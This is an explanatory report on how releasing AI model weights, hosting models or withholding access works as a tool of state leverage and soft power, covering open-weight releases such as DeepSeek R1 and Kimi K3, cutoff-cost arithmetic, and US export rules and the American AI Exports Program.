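# Releasing or withholding AI models as an instrument of state influence

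## What it means to release or withhold an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to write text, answer questions, produce code or interpret images. Its developer can publish it for anyone to download, sell access over the internet, admit a few approved customers, or keep it private, and governments increasingly try to steer that choice. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are mainly in the United States and China, so those two are in practice the supplier states. Countries whose ministries, firms or citizens use foreign models are recipient states. A supplier state might hope for leverage (the ability to change another state's decisions by threatening to withdraw something it needs) or soft power (the ability to get what it wants because others admire or trust it). How much of either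 it can realistically expect depends a good deal on what the developer hands over when it releases a model, and how much of that it can take back.

### What a model consists of

The core of a model is a very long list of numbers called weights. When someone types a question, the software converts the words into numbers, combines these with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words, one fragment at a time. Engineers use the term "inference" for running a finished model in this way. If the weights change, the same question gets a different answer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights set how a model prioritises different parts of its input.

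A model's weights are set through training. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time so that the model predicts the text better. Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, is more training on a smaller set of examples. It might teach the model to use a minority language, draft legal documents, or refuse requests for help with weapons. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Someone who obtains the weights gets the result of that spending without paying for it, though they still have to pay for computers to run the model.

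Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, by Moonshot's account in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). That fits on an ordinary external hard drive, but running the model takes much more hardware. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more of them for serving the model to customers. A chip-rental company has some reason to make running a model at home sound impractical, but even at half a byte per weight, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, several times what any single chip holds.

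### Open-weight, open-source and hosted models

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, usually without the training data. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its code and enough information about the training data for outsiders to study how the developer built it and even rebuild it. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, gives OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, as an example.

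Companies use the term "open-source" loosely. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese developer, announced its R1 model as "fully open-source". Yet according to the OSAI Index, a register of what developers disclose, the only documentation of R1's pre-training data is a claim that it amounts to 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) in Chinese and English. The chip maker NVIDIA likewise lists the training data of the Kimi K3 model as undisclosed. A state that receives such a model can use and alter it, but cannot check what data it was trained on or repeat the training process to produce the next generation.

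A hosted model stays on servers that its developer chooses, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A model can be both hosted and open-weight. DeepSeek, for example, opened a website and an API for R1 on the day it published the weights. Whether a model is Chinese or American therefore doesn't by itself determine where users' data goes. An official who types a patient's history into DeepSeek's app sends it to DeepSeek, but the history stays within the ministry if the official runs the same weights on the ministry's own machine.

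### Why nobody can recall a downloaded copy

Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's servers, which check whether the account has permission. The host can cut off a customer or a whole country by withdrawing that permission, and the next request will fail. The host can also repair a fault or replace the model for everybody overnight.

People who download a model can run and copy it without going through its developer, so the developer cannot refuse their requests. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual users. But nobody has a way to delete the copies that others have stored or reposted. A developer can release the weights of a closed model later, but cannot recall them after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev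 and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes this asymmetry as a defining feature of open weights.

In practice, a downloaded copy of a model can still depend on other companies. Ordinary companies would download the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that an American ban can reach all of these. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed that large models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well a takedown request would work. A state that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on rented American servers depends on the servers' owner instead of the developer.

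A downloaded copy of a model also becomes outdated. Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If Moonshot had offered the successor only as a hosted model, everyone with a copy of K3 would still have had a working model but would have gradually fallen behind.

### The range of access

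Many arrangements fall between open and closed models. Solaiman's *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* traces this argument to a paper she published in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk* (2023) ranks seven levels of access, from a fully closed model through API access and restricted download to a fully open one. Five forms are enough to describe most dealings between states.

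| Form of access | Who can see users' data | Who can change the model | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Whoever runs the servers, which may be the user | Anyone with a copy, the skill and the machines | Whoever runs the servers, but not the developer as such |
| Licence to run weights on local servers | The licence holder | The licence holder, as far as the terms allow | The licence holder; the developer only by legal means |
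| General hosted access | The host | The host, and users within limits the host sets | The host, or a government with authority over it |
| Hosted access for vetted users only | The host, which also knows who the users are | The host, and users within limits the host sets | The host or its government, one user at a time if they wish |
| Refusal | Nobody, since no data moves | The developer | Nobody, since no service exists |

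The table simplifies the top row most. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) describes published weights as passing through several hands. One organisation trains the model, a website distributes it, another team may fine-tune it, and a product builder connects the result to data and users. Each controls something different. Anyone who can change the model can also remove its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

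A licence for local use restricts users only to the extent that it is enforced. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese users applied Meta's open-weight models to military purposes, which the licence forbade. A supplier that wants more control must also keep control of the machines, for instance by installing sealed servers that only its own staff can open.

Hosting a model lets its developer monitor use and revoke access, which is much of its appeal to developers. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists the inability to monitor downloadable weights and the loss of control over revoking access among the motives for keeping models closed. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, but the customised version stays on the host's servers, and customers lose it when they lose access. Vetting adds a decision about who gets access, which may depend on a user's purpose, employer or nationality.

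"Withholding" a model can mean refusing a country access from the start or withdrawing access later. Withdrawal differs from refusal because the country's hospitals, tax offices and companies may already rely on the model.

### A health ministry's choice

Suppose a health ministry wants software that summarises patient records in the national language, and has narrowed its options to a hosted American model and Kimi K3.

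The ministry could start using the American model within days. It would need no chips of its own, and the provider would fix and improve the model. But the ministry would have to send its records to servers the provider chose, and either the provider or Washington could stop the summaries.

Kimi K3 reverses most of this. The records can stay in the ministry's building, staff can fine-tune the model on local medical language, and neither Moonshot nor Beijing can switch it off. But the ministry has to find several dozen expensive chips and people who can run them. Tse and colleagues add two less visible problems: fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it, and a developer's fix helps only those who install it. If the ministry rents the chips from a foreign cloud company, it loses some of the independence it wanted.

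Solaiman names three things that turn availability into practical access: resources, technical usability, and usefulness, such as coverage of languages with little digital text. Resources may be an obstacle for a poor ministry, because running a model can cost more than a subscription even if the weights are free. The ministry could use a smaller model instead. DeepSeek released six alongside R1 that need far less hardware but are less capable.

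### Three purposes behind the same decision

A company may release or withhold a model to win customers. A government may push it to do either to gain influence abroad. Both may also be trying to limit danger. Commentators on AI and geopolitics often conflate these motives, partly because the act looks the same in each case.

Giving away a model's weights can be good business. When DeepSeek announced R1, it invited users to "distill & commercialize freely" (distilling means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers) and also directed them to its own API. Moonshot said it hoped to speed the spread of frontier AI and help research. Stated motives are weak evidence, but no instruction from Beijing is needed to explain these releases.

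A government can still benefit from releases it did not plan. Leading American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open. In *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, Lim and Wen (2026) judge that this contrast suits President Xi Jinping's message of AI as an "international public good", though it is "not necessarily by geopolitical design". Users also have their own reasons for choosing a model, so picking a Chinese one does not by itself mean siding with China. Munga describes how the developer of Sunflower, a multilingual model from Uganda, built it on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, then turned to Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work because Gemma's smaller models need less computing power, fit on phones and handle speech.

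Safety arguments are the hardest to classify because they can be both sincere and convenient. China's commerce ministry presented its draft export controls of October 2026 partly as a guard against AI that writes malicious software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The article also links the controls to China's rivalry with the United States. According to Buytaert, US officials considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Critics accused the American developer Anthropic of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The dispute was partly about whether restrictions would make anyone safer or mainly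 concentrate power in the largest laboratories.

One rough way to identify a restriction's purpose is to look at whom it excludes and what would lift it. A restriction meant to limit danger should depend on what the model can do and what the user might do with it. One meant to gain influence should depend on the relationship between two governments, and ease when one of them makes a concession. A commercial restriction should end when the user pays. Real decisions are usually harder to classify. For example, the restriction by nationality that Washington asked Anthropic to impose in June 2026 fits a fear of misuse and a wish to stay ahead of rivals about equally well.

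### Timeline

- January 2025: DeepSeek published the weights of R1 under a permissive licence and described its performance as on par with o1, a closed model from the American company OpenAI.
- July 2025: President Donald Trump signed an order to promote full-stack export packages, which bundle American chips, data systems, models, security and applications for buyers abroad.
- June 2026: The US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, a restriction that it later lifted, as PBS News reported in *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).
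- July 2026: Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on the opening day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where China also launched an international AI cooperation organisation, and released the weights ten days later, on the date given by Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.
- October 2026: China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies that would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempt access through APIs, websites and apps.

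## Theories of how giving or refusing a model produces influence

Four ideas about power between states, all older than today's AI models, lead to different conclusions about whether a supplier state gains more from hosted models or from published weights.

### Dependence on a trading partner

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, on how a country can turn ordinary trade into power. Both partners gain from trade, so both lose if it stops, but they rarely lose equally. If a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods are one per cent of the neighbour's imports, the neighbour can threaten to stop buying and would lose little by doing so. Hirschman called this the "influence effect", a term the economist Barry Eichengreen also used when he restated the argument in March 2026. Hirschman's *Beyond asymmetry*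 (published online in 2009), a critical look back at the book, again discusses these asymmetries and how states might manipulate them.

For AI models, the theory predicts that a supplier's influence depends on how badly off a user would be without the model, compared with how much the supplier would lose by refusing it. Heavy use alone gives the supplier little influence. If a tax office sends a million requests a day to an American model but could switch to another within a week, the US government has hardly any influence over it.

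Ernest Liu and David Yang built a measure of how much pressure a country could exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Their measure concerns trade, so the ranking doesn't apply to AI models, but the finding supports Hirschman's view that size is a poor guide to leverage.

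### Cutting off and watching

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Money and information tend to flow through a few heavily connected hubs, because businesses save by using the same intermediary as everyone else. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, grew from roughly 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions by 2016, and its members had less reason to leave as more banks joined.

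A state with authority over a hub can bar an opponent from using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Even when the hub is on its territory, the state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owner. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could read much of the world's internet traffic but had no institution for ordering internet companies to cut other countries out. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as using one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

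A hosted model can let a government both monitor users and cut them off. If a finance ministry uses one to draft its position for a trade negotiation, the draft passes through the host's servers, and a government with the right legal powers could demand it. The same government could order the host to refuse the ministry's next request. The US government now has a legal tool of the kind Farrell and Newman found missing for the internet. The Commerce Department used export control law to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

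Developers can do neither once a model's weights have been downloaded, but the owners of computers rented to run it may be able to. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent.

The network theory fits AI models less well than it fits SWIFT. A bank needs the messaging system that other banks use, but a health ministry can summarise patient records just as well with a model that no other ministry uses. Farrell and Newman exempt the oil market from their theory because it has too many sellers for a single point of control. The market for routine AI work is also moving towards many sellers, while the market for the best models still has only a handful.

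### Attraction, standards and habits

Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" in the late 1980s to mean getting what one wants by attraction instead of coercion or payment, as Kirgizov-Barskii and Morozov explain in *Vaccine Diplomacy and Vaccine Nationalism* (2022). In Nye's account, a country's attraction depends on its political, economic and social system and on whether others want to copy it.

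That test is hard for a free download to meet. A programmer may like Alibaba's Qwen because it is good and free, without thinking better of China's political system. A gift is also close to payment, which Nye's definition excludes. For a released model to produce soft power, its users would have to know where it came from, give the state some of the credit that the company earned, and let this affect decisions the state cares about. Studies of donated vaccines have examined a similar sequence among recipients.

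Governments hope to gain soft power by releasing open models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) compares the U.S. and Chinese AI action plans, finds that both call for open models, and concludes that such models are becoming a critical part of each country's soft power. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* suggests that making model weights available could strengthen cooperation with allies and deepen relationships with developing countries. These documents are good evidence of government strategy, but much weaker evidence that open models have attracted anyone.

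The fourth route to influence is through standards, skills and habits. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said that open-source software "often becomes an industry standard" and that companies building on Meta's technology make it easier for Meta to bring innovations into its own products. Programmers learn a model's quirks, write tools for it and teach it to students, and then build their next project on it too. A supplier state may benefit if its companies' formats and chips become the normal choice. But the state can't use this kind of influence to sway a particular vote or treaty, and the habit may be easy to break, as the Sunflower developer's move from Qwen to Gemma suggests.

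| Source of influence | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off | Immediate, and possible for a single country or user | Impossible for copies that users already hold |
| Watching | The host receives prompts and answers | The developer receives only what users choose to send |
| Attraction | Possible, but a cutoff damages it | Possible, and users have less to fear |
| Standards and habits | Form around the host's interface and tools | Form around the model and what others build from it |

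### What a supplier keeps after publishing

A developer that has published a model's weights still controls the versions it has not yet released. This matters because models need maintenance. Singh and Sengupta (2025) warn in *Sovereign AI* that a state may begin with full control of a model and gradually become dependent through updates, further training and connections to foreign services.

Threatening to withhold the next version, however, works slowly, because the recipient's existing copy is just as good after the announcement. The threat also can't target one country. If Moonshot publishes its next model, a country it wants to punish can get a copy from someone else, so Moonshot would have to withhold the weights from everyone. The same applies to fixes that the developer publishes. A licence can exclude a country by name, but enforcing it against a government would mean suing, perhaps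 in that government's own courts.

Reputation still limits the developer more than the user. People adopt an open-weight model partly because they expect newer versions, so a developer that stops publishing disappoints all its users at once. It may nevertheless have to stop for financial reasons. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) points out that firms can't earn money from the downloads themselves, whereas most American firms charge for use to recover the cost of training. A recipient could therefore lose access to future versions even if no government meant to put pressure on it.

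A supplier that publishes a model's weights gives up leverage in exchange for reach. Published weights can be used where a hosted model can't, for example in organisations that aren't allowed to send their private code to an outside service, a use that *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes. The reach is widest among users who have or can hire some machines and engineers.

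### What a cutoff costs

An example with invented numbers illustrates Hirschman's argument. An agency gains 10 a month from a hosted model, after paying for it, and would gain 7 a month from a substitute running on local machines. The supplier then cuts the agency off without warning. The agency has no model for two months, then pays 5 to switch and uses the substitute for the rest of the year.

The two empty months cost it 20. In each of the ten remaining months it gains 3 less than before, which makes 30. With the 5 for switching, the year's loss is 55. In general,

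loss = *d* × *g* + (12 − *d*) × (*g* − *s*) + *c*

where *d* is the number of months without a model, *g* the monthly gain from the hosted model, *s* the gain from the substitute and *c* the expense of switching. Economists usually count all three kinds of loss (money, time and lower performance) as the switching cost.

If the agency had already installed the substitute and kept it on standby, it would lose only 3 a month, or 36 over the year. If the substitute were also nearly as good as the original, gaining 9 a month instead of 7, the yearly loss would fall to 12.

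| | Substitute gains 7 a month | Substitute gains 9 a month |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 55 | 35 |
| Substitute on standby | 36 | 12 |

With these numbers, preparation and a better substitute help about equally. The agency controls its own preparation, but the quality of the substitute depends mostly on what other developers publish.

The standby figures exclude what the agency spent on preparing. With the weaker substitute, being prepared saves 19 if a cutoff comes. An agency that sees a 5 per cent chance of a cutoff in the coming year should therefore spend at most about 1 on it, and many agencies would sensibly do nothing. At a 30 per cent chance, it should spend up to 5.7.

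### Threats and promises

Suppose the supplier's government demands a concession, such as a vote at the United Nations or a ban on a rival's telecoms equipment, and the recipient government values what it would give up at 40. An unprepared recipient facing a loss of 55 should give in if it is sure the supplier will act. A recipient with a standby should refuse, because it would lose only 36.

Recipients are seldom sure that a supplier will carry out its threat. If this one sees only an even chance of that, its expected loss from refusing is 27.5, and it should refuse even when unprepared. Carrying out the threat would also cost the supplying company money. If the agency pays 2 a month for the model, cutting it off costs the company 24 over a year. If two other customers of the same size see this and leave, the company loses another 48. The government that gives the order doesn't bear these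 losses directly, which makes the threat more believable, but the company has a strong reason to lobby against it.

The recipient also has to believe that conceding will help. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a cutoff even after it concedes, then conceding reduces the risk only from 50 to 20 per cent, and the most it should give up is 30 per cent of 55, or 16.5. A supplier has to convince others both that it will cut off those who refuse and that it will spare those who comply. Acting without warning makes the threat more believable, but it also makes others doubt that complying will protect them.

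A company can promise reliable access in a contract, but its government can override the contract. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access in June 2026 with no contractual remedy. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access for allies, which might help if breaking them had serious consequences for the government that gave them. A copy of the weights is a more dependable guarantee because the recipient keeps it whatever happens to the relationship, but this also means that the supplier can no longer cut the recipient off.

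### Why leverage wears away

Farrell and Newman expected states to respond to such pressure by looking for ways to leave the network. They cite China, which reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from supply chains in 2018. They also quote President Vladimir Putin, who said after Western threats to cut Russia off from SWIFT that more countries were looking for ways to depend less on the dollar. They argue that states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The histories of satellite navigation and encryption offer longer tests of this idea.

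R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a commentary critical of restrictions, applies this to AI. It argues that the June 2026 cutoff, which took Anthropic's two models offline worldwide for 18 days, helped Chinese open-weight developers and showed the world that Washington had a "kill switch". The direction of the effect is plausible. In the invented example, a standby costing 3 a year becomes worth buying when a cutoff elsewhere raises the agency's estimate of the danger from 5 to 30 per cent. A commentary can't establish whether many real agencies made that calculation, which would take usage data.

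Leverage can also shrink without any threat when a rival publishes a better model. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple case in which a closed model earns money only for how much better it is than the best open model. If *n* customers use the closed model for *k* days, revenue is *n* × *k* × (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)), where *y* and *x* are the training costs of the closed and open models, and *f* converts training cost into value for users. Revenue falls to zero when the open model catches up.

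The same gap limits the harm a cutoff can do. Raising the free substitute from 7 to 9 reduced the unprepared agency's loss from 55 to 35. If the hosted model is American and the free one Chinese, that improvement removes more than a third of Washington's leverage over the agency, whether or not anyone in Beijing intended it, though it gives Beijing no power to cut the agency off. This seems to me the strongest strategic argument for a supplier that is behind to publish its weights.

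Competing suppliers limit a provider's influence less than the simple theory suggests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) treats open release as the arrival of an additional credible supplier, and reports that some American firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money. Yet many users keep paying several times the price of open models, which the paper takes as a sign of substantial switching costs, though they may also be paying for better answers. Some customers also want a company they can hold responsible when something goes wrong, which a downloaded model doesn't provide.

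The gap also varies by task. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 assessment by the British and American governments in which Kimi K3 and leading closed models tried to attack a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. A tax office that wants letters summarised may lose little by switching to Kimi K3, while an agency that uses AI to find weaknesses in a power grid's software could lose a great deal. Frontier models therefore probably give states leverage mainly in a few demanding uses, including cyber defence.

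### Formal models of release

Several researchers have turned the release decision into mathematics, but mostly with companies, attackers and defenders as the players, and not states.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, observes that a restriction delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. The paper assumes that well-equipped attackers and ordinary defenders each have a chance of finding a substitute that stays constant over time. Commey's illustrative rates give attackers an average wait of about 1.05 years and defenders 1.43. After one year of restriction, about 61 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it at the start would have helped defenders more, because more of them would otherwise still be waiting. However, casual attackers with no other source would gain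 the most, and nobody can recall the weights if the release goes badly.

Commey compares four policies: hosted or otherwise controlled access, a head start for chosen defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and how often depends heavily on the range of values allowed. Commey chose those values to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data. The analysis also has no separate term for sudden withdrawal or political capture of the provider, although leverage depends on these. Its most useful contribution here is the waiting time for a substitute, which serves the same purpose as the two empty months in the agency's calculation.

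*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) comes closer to describing rivalry. It models a winner-takes-all race to develop a technology, in which each player decides how much of its work to open. Publishing weights counts as partial opening. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. When players can only open or close their work, determining whether a non-trivial equilibrium of fixed choices exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method settles every large case efficiently. The players could be read as countries, but influence abroad is rarely winner-takes-all, since a country such as Kenya can use both American and Chinese models at the same time.

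In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), by Christoph Landolt and colleagues, a laboratory commits to a release plan before attackers and defenders respond. Nobody can observe the capabilities the paper needs as inputs, so it uses estimates from a panel of language models that judge benchmark results, which is a weak basis for precise conclusions. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), the developer of a general model and a specialist firm bargain over revenue, while a regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open. Neither paper includes a foreign government that might want something in return for access.

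*AI Sovereignty* (2026) maps how countries might use diplomatic, economic and military measures to manipulate access to AI. The map is a qualitative diagram of causes and effects, so it doesn't yet produce numerical results, but its developers plan to turn it into a simulation.

Singh and Sengupta model the recipient's side. A government chooses a level of openness to foreign technology, *O*, between 0 (self-sufficiency) and 1 (full integration). Openness brings benefits that grow ever more slowly and a risk of exposure that grows steadily. The best level is where a little more openness would add as much risk as benefit. Solving their equation gives

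*O* = (1 − *α*) × *g* / (*λ* × *p*) − 1/*k*

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Here *α* is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, *g* and *k* describe the benefits of openness, *λ* is its sensitivity to risk, and *p* is the added exposure from each step towards openness. A threat from a supplier would raise *p*, and the best level of openness would fall, much as Farrell and Newman expected. But Singh and Sengupta treat *p* as a fixed number. In a game between states, the suppliers would be choosing it, by deciding whether to host, publish or threaten, while each recipient decided how far to depend on them. None of these models combines the two decisions.

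## What American laws, programmes and access agreements say

Since January 2025 the US government has tried first rationing American AI abroad and then promoting it, while keeping the power to refuse it. The rules, calls for proposals and declarations behind these policies are good evidence of what officials want and what the law lets them do, but weak evidence of effects abroad, because a government can sign an American declaration and still download DeepSeek.

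### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced American chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get practically none. Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, fell into a middle tier, with licence requirements and national ceilings on the number of chips.

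The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. Companies needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, with exemptions for companies based in the allied tier. The rule did not control published weights, or the weights of closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. A Chinese developer could therefore have loosened the American control by releasing a strong open-weight model, without any decision by the US government.

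Using a hosted model over the internet doesn't move its weights, so a ministry in the middle tier could still have bought a subscription to a controlled model. But it would have struggled to get a copy of the weights to run on its own premises. The weight control therefore favoured hosted access and the leverage that comes with it. The directive of June 2026 went further by barring non-US nationals from using two Anthropic models at all, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts.

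In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) describe the rule as an attempt to balance control over technology, promotion of American products and bargaining power in deals between countries. In the same article, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they advised the new administration to keep some version of the tiers and to use chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states". Allies had reacted badly to the rule, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

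The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025 but did not remove the text until November 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau states there that the rule "has never been enforced". The rule therefore shows how one administration hoped to divide the world into tiers, but gives no evidence of how countries would have behaved within them.

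The November text also affects access to models. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they do. An American cloud provider in Jakarta can therefore buy chips without the licence an Indonesian competitor needs, which makes Indonesians more likely to run their models on American-owned machines. The bureau also openly threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rules with penalties, including import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system.

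Deals with individual governments have partly replaced the tiers. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes one under which Washington will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, including up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) The announcement mentions the chips alongside Qatar's May 2025 promise of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, but does not say that one was given in return for the other.

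### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, on promoting exports of American AI, on 23 July 2025. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, says such exports will strengthen ties with allies, spread American standards, reduce reliance on adversaries' systems and "maintain technological dominance". Abrams's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* explains that the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme. The department announced one on the ninetieth day. Companies could not apply until April 2026, and Axios's *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) called the rollout delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion".

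The detailed terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies apply as a consortium, a team that can together supply a full-stack export package with five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. systems for moving and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and the systems around them
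5. applications for a particular use, such as health care, farming or tax administration

A buyer doesn't have to take all five. A ministry that already owns servers could order only a model and an application.

Most of the conditions concern nationality. An American company must lead each consortium. The department presumes that hardware meets the requirement if at least 51 per cent of its value is US content, though a package below that line can still qualify. A model's owner must normally be at least 51 per cent American-owned and controlled, but open-weight models from friendly countries can qualify if an American company deploys, fine-tunes, secures and supports them.

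Open-weight models from developers in a "country of concern", a category that includes China, cannot qualify. This excludes Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. The notice does not make clear whether derivative models from elsewhere, such as Uganda's Qwen-based Sunflower, can qualify. Chinese-owned firms also cannot serve as subcontractors or local installers, which rules out an obvious partner in countries where such a firm runs much of the telecoms network.

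With special permission, foreign companies can lead on hardware or models as "national champions", but only in their home country. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) gives the example of the French developer Mistral, which could supply the model in a package for France. This concession has some appeal for Washington because France keeps its champion while the champion becomes more dependent on American chips and cloud services.

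These conditions all bind the sellers. The notice places no requirements on foreign buyers beyond the usual export-control checks, so a health ministry could install an American package and keep using Kimi K3 for other work. Washington would have to seek any concession in return separately, and GPPi, a Berlin think tank, thinks it might. In GPPi's scenario, American negotiators offer restricted technology only to countries that buy the whole AI stack from American suppliers, or promise concessions on other issues to countries that choose American AI over Chinese or domestic alternatives.

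#### What a chosen consortium gets

The department puts a chosen package on a "menu" that American diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may also get introductions to officials, priority in the review of export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. Officials decide case by case which of these it receives. According to the International Trade Administration, being chosen does not guarantee a licence, finance or any particular form of advocacy.

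The buyer has even less certainty, because nothing in the notice obliges anybody to supply a substitute if Washington restricts a model after a hospital network has installed the package. After the June restrictions, a group of U.S. senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that customers and allies who can't predict whether they will keep access "will plan around that uncertainty". This is a forecast by politicians who wanted more information from the executive branch, but it is consistent with the switching costs buyers face.

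The department chooses packages by judging whether they serve the national interest, without a scoring formula. A proposal has a stronger case if it names a market where American diplomacy could sway a buyer who is deciding between American and Chinese technology. This is the closest thing in the notice to a test of influence. Officials otherwise have wide discretion, and GPPi fears they could reward companies for their political connections.

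#### From 78 applications to 33 consortia

The department had received 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but GPPi reports that former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected.

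On 16 November the department named its first consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) gives their number as 33, which is 42 per cent of the applications. The other 45 have not necessarily been rejected, since the programme has no cap on numbers and further decisions may follow. The decisions were somewhat late, because under the published timetable a complete proposal that arrived on the last day should have had an answer by about 20 September.

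In one package that Stan describes, the software company Salesforce offers its own cloud platform on American infrastructure, a data-management product, and AI agents that run on its own models and those of other companies. Because the service is hosted, Salesforce and the developers that supply the other models can end it. Applications opened on 30 November for a second phase, in which companies can seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

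### Promoting open models

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* describes open models as strategically valuable because they could become standards in business and research worldwide. It leaves the decision to publish with the developer but says the government should support open models, for example by helping start-ups and academics get computing power. Daniels and Dohmen call this a shift in American policy. They want the government to go further by supporting open developers more strongly, adjusting export controls, and giving companies incentives to adopt permissive licences.

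Promoting open models partly conflicts with exporting hosted packages, because an agency that has a good American open-weight model as a backup can easily cope with losing an American hosted one. An official could still reasonably want both, since open models can reach users who would never pay for a package.

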